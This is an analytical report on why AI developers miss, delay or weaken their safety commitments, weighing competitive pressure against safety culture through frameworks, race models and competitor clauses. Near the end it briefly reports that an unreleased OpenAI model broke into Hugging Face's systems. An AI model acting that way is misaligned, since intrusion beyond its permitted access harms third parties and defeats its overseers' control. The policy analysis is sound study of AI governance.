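# Competitive pressure as an explanation for AI developers' safety commitment lapses

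## Safety commitments, lapses and the two explanations

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2023 these developers have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to protect them from theft, and in some cases to hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready. They have kept some of these promises but have missed, met late or rewritten others.

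Observers often take such failures as signs of a poor safety culture, meaning that the company cares too little about risk. An alternative explanation is competitive pressure, which comes from rivals' launches, the need for outside capital and the fear of falling behind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that commitments tend to erode over time because safety spending is a cost that rivals can undercut.

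The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the cause is a bad company culture, the company could improve under new leaders, and customers or governments could meanwhile shift their trust to a better company. If the cause is competitive pressure, new leaders would soon face the same choices as the old ones, and rules that bind all competitors at once would probably do more good.

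### What developers have promised

The first large set of promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies agreed with the US government to eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find flaws, which is known as red-teaming, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and support research on social risks and on useful applications.

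The commitments were voluntary, and the companies intended them to last only until regulation covered the same issues. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could keep releasing models without those commitments applying. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

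*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A company could score zero on an indicator without having broken its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such proof, and nobody had set up any monitoring.

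The next set of commitments came out of an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies had signed. Four more joined later. The signatories' main promise was that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and for the safeguards it requires at each level of capability. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below their own thresholds.

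Most frameworks use if-then rules. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches "High" biological capability if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework then bars OpenAI from deploying the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research nonprofit that introduced the idea in 2023. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a deployment, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include provisions for changing the framework itself.

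*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the same twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks describe important decisions, including whether to pause, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". This makes it unclear how much they bind companies, and outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

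Until recently, a developer that broke its safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. California changed this in part with SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026. The law lets the largest developers write their own frameworks but requires them to publish and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches.

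### Four kinds of lapse

A commitment is a developer's public promise to do or not do something that outsiders could, at least in principle, check. A lapse is any failure to keep a commitment as first made. The four kinds of lapse differ considerably in how much blame they invite.

In a breach, the commitment was in force and the developer did not meet it. OpenAI is currently accused of one. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released three models between June and September, including GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses the company of violating the law. OpenAI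 says it is confident that it complies, and it did test the models under its Preparedness Framework.

Late performance means that a developer does what it promised, but after the date it gave. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, which committed it to producing a framework by the French summit of February 2025. On 20 February its document was still a draft, as a link in the March 2025 edition of METR's overview shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a later version dated 20 August 2025. A lenient reader could count the draft as performance and conclude that xAI delivered an unfinished framework roughly on time.

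In a weakening, a developer openly rewrites a commitment so that it requires less. The best-known case is Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which walked back the company's pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready.

The rules allow developers to weaken their safety commitments openly. Under the Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future" as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. This applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one containing the promise not to develop or deploy in extreme cases. SB 53 also leaves the content of a framework to the company. A developer that lowers a requirement, explains why, and releases a model under the new version the next day may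 therefore have complied with everything in force on both days.

There are still good reasons to count weakenings as lapses. If only breaches counted, a developer could avoid ever having a lapse by rewriting each rule shortly before it became inconvenient. Some rewrites are sensible, since the science of testing moves quickly and an early rule may turn out to be useless. But Stelling and colleagues found that developers often publish neither a change log nor a justification, and without these an outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer is adapting a rule to new knowledge or backing away from it.

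The remaining kind is the use of an exception written into the commitment itself. The Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. A developer that withholds a test result on those grounds has used the exception. Well-documented cases are scarce, partly because a developer using an exception like this one withholds the evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a more controversial exception, a competitor clause that allows weaker safeguards when a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

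These definitions bias any count of lapses against developers that promise more, because they have more commitments to break, and against developers that announce changes to their rules, because announced changes are easier to detect than quiet violations. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has not published a framework, so it has no framework commitments to break. But it received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades AI companies on their safety practices.

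### Why lapses pass for evidence of culture

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that shape how an organization treats risk when no rule or supervisor decides the matter. It largely determines, for example, whether an engineer reports an odd test result two days before a launch and whether her manager thanks her for it. A disposition is a broader concept, an organization's lasting tendency to act in a certain way across different situations. Safety culture is one source of it, and a founder's convictions or a board's powers could be others.

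Outsiders cannot observe any of this directly, and company documents are a poor substitute because paragraphs about culture are easy to write. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on risk culture, meaning the tone that leaders set, staff awareness of risk, and the freedom to speak up. Eight companies scored 10% or less. xAI was among the better ones with 50%, yet reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there half a year later.

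A lapse looks like better evidence because the company has acted, usually on a known date, when keeping its word would have meant giving something up. People therefore tend to read lapses as signs of a company's character. "The OpenAI Files", a report compiled by two nonprofit watchdogs, used legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts to question OpenAI's commitment to safe development (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, the Future of Life Institute similarly called several companies' stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what they do.

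Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He had jointly led a team called Superalignment, to which OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said the team never received it. If they are right, this was an early breach of a safety commitment. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the most quoted statement in this debate, which Leike wrote on leaving: "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years. OpenAI defended its safety practices.

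Most readers took this as a judgment of the company's character. A commentator at Lawfare inferred from the departures and the end of the team that OpenAI was "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". Leike's other remarks give that reading some support, since he described a long disagreement with the leadership about core priorities, which leaders choose.

Leike's sentence contains both explanations. He wrote that safety culture had given way to products, which companies sell in competition with one another. He also described a change over several years, which is hard to explain by a fixed trait, so something around OpenAI or inside it had changed. Competitive pressure may have come first and weakened the culture, in which case both explanations are true of the company at different times. The pressure explanation also needs an extra assumption, because Leike names no rival, and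 a company may want shiny products for money or glory even without a competitor.

### Telling the actor from the situation

Psychologists have studied the same problem in judgments about individuals. In a 1977 paper, the Stanford social psychologist Lee Ross argued that people tend to explain what others do by their personalities and overlook their circumstances, which he called the fundamental attribution error. A Stanford account of his work traces the idea partly to his own experience of academic questioning. Because the questioner chooses the topics, he can pick ones he knows about and seem cleverer than the person answering, when the difference lies mostly in their roles.

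Applied to AI developers, Ross's argument is only a warning, because blaming disposition is not always a mistake. The Goethe-Institut points out in its summary of later research that people who criticize the character of those who wronged them are sometimes right. People also tend to explain their own behaviour by circumstances, according to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*. If companies do the same, a developer would blame competition for its lapses whether or not competition was the cause. The comparison with individuals is also loose, because a company that decides to race at the frontier on borrowed or invested money has helped to create its own situation, whereas a person in a quiz does not choose the role.

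Harold Kelley, another social psychologist, proposed in the 1960s that people can sort causes by asking three questions. Do others in the same situation do the same? Does this actor do it only in this situation? Does the actor do it each time the situation arises? Simply Psychology gives the example of Tom, who laughs at every comedian, every time, while nobody else does, so the likely cause is Tom. If the whole room laughed, and Tom laughed only at this comedian and did so every night, the likely cause would be the comedian.

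For a developer, the situation is a rival's launch or an urgent need for capital. Competitive pressure is the more likely cause if most developers lapse under it, if a given developer lapses only under it, and if this happens again at the next launch. Disposition becomes more likely if one developer lapses when comparable developers under the same pressure do not, and keeps lapsing when the pressure is low. Checking whether lapses recur mainly helps rule out accidents. One deadline missed in a month when half the testing team had left is weak evidence for either explanation.

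When nearly every developer lapses, the character of any single company explains little, though the evidence on what other developers do is harder to interpret than it looks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause, some of them with conditions that refer to competitors. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to let government testers examine models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not done so by late April 2024.

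However, the situation developers share may not be competitive. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 11 of 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them hardly develop models, and others may have kept quiet for security reasons, so poor drafting and secrecy could explain much of that result without competitive pressure. Developers could also share a culture, since they hire from the same small pool of researchers and read each other's frameworks.

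The two explanations can also combine. A developer's culture may determine how strongly it reacts to pressure, in which case lapses would follow rival launches at some companies but not others. If pressure has damaged a developer's culture, lapses could continue long after the pressure is gone. The table lists the predictions of each explanation taken alone.

| | If competitive pressure causes lapses | If lasting differences in safety culture cause lapses |
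|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Lapses cluster around rivals' launches and periods when the developer needs capital. | Lapses also occur in quiet periods, with no clear link to what rivals do. |
| **Differences between developers** | Developers under similar pressure lapse at similar rates, and those under the most pressure lapse most. | Some developers lapse more than others under the same pressure, and their ranking stays much the same for years. |
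| **Behaviour when pressure falls** | Lapses become rarer, and developers may restore commitments they had weakened. | The lapse rate of each developer hardly changes until its leadership, staff or habits do. |

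## What competitive pressure is and how it could cause a lapse

Competitive pressure is whatever in a developer's situation puts it at a disadvantage to rivals if it keeps a commitment. It can explain a lapse only if someone can measure it without looking at the lapse. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the lapse is used as evidence of the pressure that is supposed to explain it. The pressure has at least five sources, which do not always rise and fall together.

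| Source | Possible measures | How far the developer chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival launches** | Release dates of comparable models, and their lead over the developer's best model on shared tests | It does not choose the launch, but it does choose to compete at the frontier. |
| **Lost customers** | Market share, cancelled contracts, and revenue growth compared with forecasts | Partly, since its own prices, product faults and usage rules also drive customers away. |
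| **Funding rounds and share offerings** | Dates of rounds and filings, and the months of spending that its cash would cover | It mostly chooses the timing, unless cash is short. |
| **Compute costs** | Fixed payments due each quarter, as a share of revenue or cash | Almost entirely when it signs a contract, and hardly at all afterwards. |
| **National rivalry** | The gap between the best American and Chinese models, and the dates of government statements and rules | Very little, though it can lobby and can decide how much to invoke the rivalry. |

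Rival launches are the easiest source of competitive pressure to measure because their dates are public. But simply counting them would mislead, because three weak models in a month put less pressure on a developer than one that beats its best product. Companies also launch in response to one another. If two companies each bring a release forward because of the other, neither date can be treated as an outside cause of the pressure.

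In an industry growing as fast as AI, losing customers mostly means growing more slowly than expected. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes a rough patch. He thinks OpenAI's Astra model impressed customers, but he also mentions dislike of several Anthropic models and a possible seasonal dip. Sales figures alone are not enough to separate these causes.

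A developer's own restraint can also reduce its sales. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors the resulting dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Such losses would make restraint expensive even if no rival had launched anything.

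A share offering is an ambiguous sign of pressure, because a company may sell shares either when it needs money or when the price is good. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion when it filed for its offering in October 2026, so it did not need the money to survive the next quarter. A company can also have some choice about when to go public. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts.

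A developer creates future pressure on itself when it signs compute contracts. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could also put the company in default on other agreements. Once a developer has signed such contracts, each month without a new product to sell costs it more. Contracting for too little computing also hurts a developer, and Anthropic admits that it underestimated its needs in the past.

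*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes an exercise for company boards that would combine several of these sources. Before approving a launch, the board would ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay: which computing bills continue, what the company still owes its customers, and what happens to cash, forecasts and pay. The cost of the delay, as a share of available cash, would probably be the best single measure of pressure on a given date. Outsiders could only approximate it from published accounts.

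National rivalry affects all American developers at about the same time. ABC News lists competition with China and a White House that does not want to lose its lead among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. This rivalry could help explain why most American developers lapse in the same year, but not why one lapses and another does not.

### From a rival's launch to a lapse

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in mid-June after eight weeks of testing, but a rival releases a better one in mid-April. The developer moves its own date to mid-May. Its testers now have four weeks, so they drop the slowest work, such as trials of whether the model helps novices with dangerous biology. The engineers get the test results too late to finish the safeguards. In May the company can still postpone the release. Otherwise, it must break its safety framework, use an exception, or rewrite the rule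 before the release.

Sharma describes how the last of these steps might look inside a company. The company has promised customers a delivery date and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees a shortfall in the quarter's results.

The same thing can happen over years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's capabilities stay below the level it knows how to handle. In a race, developers spend less time at each level of capability, so they finish less safety research before reaching the next. Anthropic acknowledges a similar risk in a prospectus passage found by Mills, warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The argument is weaker if better models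 also speed up safety research, because developers would then lose less of that research by racing.

Pressure can also affect the test result. If the testers conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the framework requires no extra safeguards and nobody records a lapse. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. If any developer did, a count of lapses would not include those judgments.

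Someone could refuse at each step. Anthropic tells investors that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Under its scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Even under competitive pressure, the outcome could therefore still depend on safety culture, because a tester's objection might never reach those two people.

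When a company weakens a safety rule after a rival's launch, the timing alone is weak evidence that competitive pressure was the cause. Documents showing what happened in between would make that explanation much stronger, for example a release plan that changed the week after the rival's launch, or a list of safeguards that were unfinished when the company released its own product. Without such documents, it remains possible that the company changed the rule because it was badly written.

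### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how competition can reduce safety even when every team wants to avoid a disaster. In their model, several teams race to build the first advanced AI. Four quantities matter:

- n is the number of teams.
- μ (mu) is the spread of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
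- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and explains that capability means how fast a team could build the AI if it took no precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's level of safety. If it does, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

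In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level, s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s on average, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
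3. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n. In that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster that costs it a payoff of 1. The expected loss is ε/n.

Every team cuts its safety a little when the gain from doing so is larger than the loss, and adds some when the gain is smaller. Teams stop adjusting when the two are equal, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). Since safety cannot exceed 1, s = min(1, μ/(ne)). Armstrong and colleagues reach the same solution, with a disaster risk of 1 − s.

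With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose s = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, which is complete safety. With three teams, s falls to about 0.67, and with five it falls to 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. The model contains no promises, but one is easy to add. If every team had pledged a safety level of 0.8, the teams in a two-team race would keep the pledge and those in a five-team race would break it, even though the teams themselves were no different.

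In this formula, n describes a team's situation and e describes the team itself, so the model includes both explanations of lapses. Changing e can matter as much as changing n. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 would choose complete safety, while two teams with an enmity of 1 would choose a safety level of only 0.5. The formula also multiplies n by e, so extra competitors do more harm when the teams hate losing. With an enmity of 0.1, even ten teams would choose complete safety.

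However, enmity is only a rough stand-in for a poor safety culture. A developer may dread a rival's victory because it considers the rival reckless, so its high enmity would come from concern for safety. Enmity can also depend on the situation, since Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust or merging projects. Their model gives all teams the same level of enmity, so it cannot represent one careful developer among careless ones, although they note in a footnote that a refined version could.

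A rival's launch also matters because it shows everyone how capable the rival is. In a second version of the model, all capabilities are public, and the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, a team that leads by 0.5 chooses complete safety, but a team that leads by 0.1 chooses a level of only 0.2. A launch that narrows the gap therefore reduces safety even if the number of teams stays the same. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, public information raises the average risk of disaster from zero to 42%.

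Real developers choose their level of safety repeatedly, not just once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology and can each decide to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a limited level of technology, provided that both are known to be rational. If they find out only after a long delay, both may race until there is a disaster, because neither wants to stop first. Seeing a rival's restraint is therefore mostly helpful in this model, whereas the danger in the older model comes from seeing a rival's progress.

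*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and slowing down are both stable outcomes, so the same two firms in the same situation could end up in either. Whether they keep their promises may then depend on what each expects the other to do, which further complicates the choice between pressure and disposition as explanations for a lapse.

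All these models simplify what is at stake. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner takes everything, whereas an AI developer in second place still has customers. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states competing over a dangerous military technology and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. Ordinary competition for software customers may be milder, unless developers believe that the first to build a very powerful AI will win permanently.

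### Whether investors would tolerate costly commitments

The race models leave out the people who pay for the race. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht put them at the centre of an essay, *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024). Gallagher summarizes their claim as being that investors and compute providers "will not tolerate safety commitments that impede returns". The argument has five premises:

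1. Even a developer that cares most about safety has to stay at the frontier, because it needs to understand the newest models and attract talented staff.
2. Staying there takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors can pay for it.
3. These funders want profits. They are very unlikely to spend billions on a model that the developer might withhold for altruistic reasons, when they could fund a less cautious company or build their own.
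4. Funders can enforce their wishes by moving their computing power elsewhere, and the researchers will follow it.
5. A developer that resists will therefore fall behind, and a more profit-driven one will take its place.

Hermle and Leicht conclude that companies will drop their safety frameworks as soon as these become inconvenient. Their essay is a clear statement of the pressure explanation because it doesn't require anyone to be malicious. It differs from the race model in that a developer may lapse even without a rival's launch, if its funders fear that one is coming.

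Their main example is OpenAI's failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss him, and Microsoft, the company's largest backer, did not have a seat on it. Yet within days Microsoft came close to taking over most of the staff and computing power, and Altman returned. The episode is good evidence for the fourth premise but weaker evidence for the third, because the board dismissed a chief executive rather than withholding a model. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, from the same summer, is more cautious and calls the role of investors in the race unclear.

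Founder control should protect a developer only from pressure that investors apply through votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and many of the company's strategic partners hold shares without votes. Ordinary shareholders would therefore struggle to remove managers for delaying a model. But a funder without votes, as Microsoft was at OpenAI in 2023, can still decline to provide more money.

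Anthropic still needs a great deal of money. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in November. Together with its cash in October, that would cover little more than a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from future sales, loans or new investors, so its founders may still worry about a bad quarter even if they never have to worry about a shareholder vote.

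Public-benefit status tests the third premise more directly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this. But the offering raised more than any before it. OpenAI also attracted billions while it capped investors' profits. The claim that funders back only companies that seem to pursue maximum profit is therefore too strong.

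This does not prove that the investors would accept a costly delay. Hermle and Leicht argue that such structures survive only because they have not yet interfered with profits. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in the prospectus, and he reads the document as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. Investors may have bought the shares believing that the company would seldom give up much money for safety. A more defensible version of the argument is that investors tolerate restraint but pay less for shares or demand harder terms because of it. Pressure would then increase with a developer's need for new money, which researchers can measure.

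A good reputation for safety could offset some of that cost. Hermle and Leicht accept that a safe and reliable model is often the better product. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this effect in a race model where careful teams are slower and pay more, but careless teams risk being found out and losing all their income from the market. Cutting corners is then worthwhile only if the benefit of extra speed outweighs the risk of getting caught.

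Hermle and Leicht doubt that this risk was large. Meta had not published a safety framework when they wrote, and they saw no sign that its business had suffered. Reputation also depends on what customers can see. Customers will notice if a model leaks their data or gives dangerous advice, but probably not if the developer cut a test for biological weapons from eight weeks to four. A company could therefore lapse on its most important commitments without losing the customers who chose it for its safety.

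## Clauses that allow weaker safeguards when a rival has them

At least six developers refer to rivals' models in their safety frameworks, and some have a competitor clause like OpenAI's. A company writes such a clause before it lapses on a commitment, so the clause cannot be an excuse invented afterwards.

### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI added its clause in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area a model can reach "High" capability, which makes an existing danger considerably worse, or "Critical" capability, which creates a new kind of danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another leading developer has a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards.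 It must meet five conditions:

1. It must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
2. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.
5. It must share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

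According to Fortune (2025), critics focused on a single line in OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025): if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The next sentence of the announcement gives all the conditions for an adjustment except the last, so the clause is stricter than the quotation suggests.

The clause still leaves OpenAI to decide whether it has met the conditions. Under the framework's general rules, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has to share evidence that it remains more careful than its rival, but not evidence that overall risk would stay the same, which is harder to establish. The clause also has no end date, so OpenAI would not have to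 restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

The framework's trigger is broader than the one in the announcement, which mentions a rival releasing a dangerous system. Under the framework, developing one is enough. A model that stays inside a rival's company can hardly help an outside attacker unless someone steals it, and OpenAI would struggle to confirm the model's abilities from outside.

OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. It could accept weaker protection on those grounds, and the framework would not require OpenAI to announce an adjustment.

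OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the clause. Using it requires a public acknowledgement, so the absence of one is fairly good evidence, but it doesn't show how much rivals' models count in ordinary reviews. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time and required stronger safeguards for it, having already slowed some training in August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI could have used the clause then only if a rival had a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, and it did not claim that one did, so this was not necessarily a decision to leave the clause unused.

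It is also unclear what the clause would allow for a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 text did not yet specify safeguards for that level and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had done so. The clause mentions only the level of safeguards, though OpenAI might argue that it also lets the company skip the halt.

OpenAI is now revising the whole framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives a second reason, which is that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an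 era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not mention the competitor clause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices in late September. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the clause was apparently still in force.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers EU rules and SB 53, does not contain the clause. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, with no exception for what rivals do. When it published this document in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so both documents apply. Weakening safeguards as the clause permits could therefore still violate the *Frontier Governance Framework*, although OpenAI itself decides which risks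 are acceptable.

### Similar wording at other developers

Anthropic had an exception of this kind before OpenAI did. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. The policy's example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help defend against it.

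*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how this exception grew. From October 2024, it covered any other company that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world. The company no longer had to be a bad actor. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards because its contribution to the risk "would be small".

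Anthropic's conditions differed from those OpenAI adopted six months later. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate it, but did not promise to stay more careful than the rival. The May 2025 version of the policy kept the same wording, but version 3.0, from 2026, covers competitors in an appendix.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, did not mention rivals' safeguards. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower version, which lets it choose lower security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The company also states that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole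 industry uses them. That reasoning could become a reason never to adopt them.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning one that would not occur without that particular model. If a rival's model could enable the same attack, Meta's model might never reach the threshold, however capable it was. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice. OpenAI, by contrast, measures biological capability against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model cannot make OpenAI's own model look less dangerous on that measure. Rivals therefore matter only when OpenAI decides on safeguards.

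Microsoft and Amazon also compare new models with tools already available, which may include rivals' models. That makes six companies, out of the thirteen organisations that had safety frameworks in October 2025. All six introduced or broadened their wording between October 2024 and April 2025.

The six companies may have adopted these clauses around the same time for reasons other than shared competitive pressure. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, when the Seoul commitments required signatories to have a framework. Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its safety reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which risks to track. The idea of a competitor clause may have spread in the same way.

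### Whether total risk would stay the same

The case for these clauses depends on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds over some baseline. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the models of an earlier year, or the developer's previous model. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than a model's total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. Competitor clauses are unusual because they use a rival's model as the baseline.

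Only Anthropic and OpenAI give a detailed justification. Suppose a rival releases a model that can help users create a dangerous virus and has no safeguards to stop them. A terrorist whom ChatGPT refuses to help can switch to the rival's model. OpenAI would be spending time and money on a safeguard that prevents few attacks.

This argument is strongest for safeguards that protect model weights from theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing OpenAI's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to accept this reasoning for security when the comparison is with openly available models. The code does not make clear whether developers may apply it to other safeguards.

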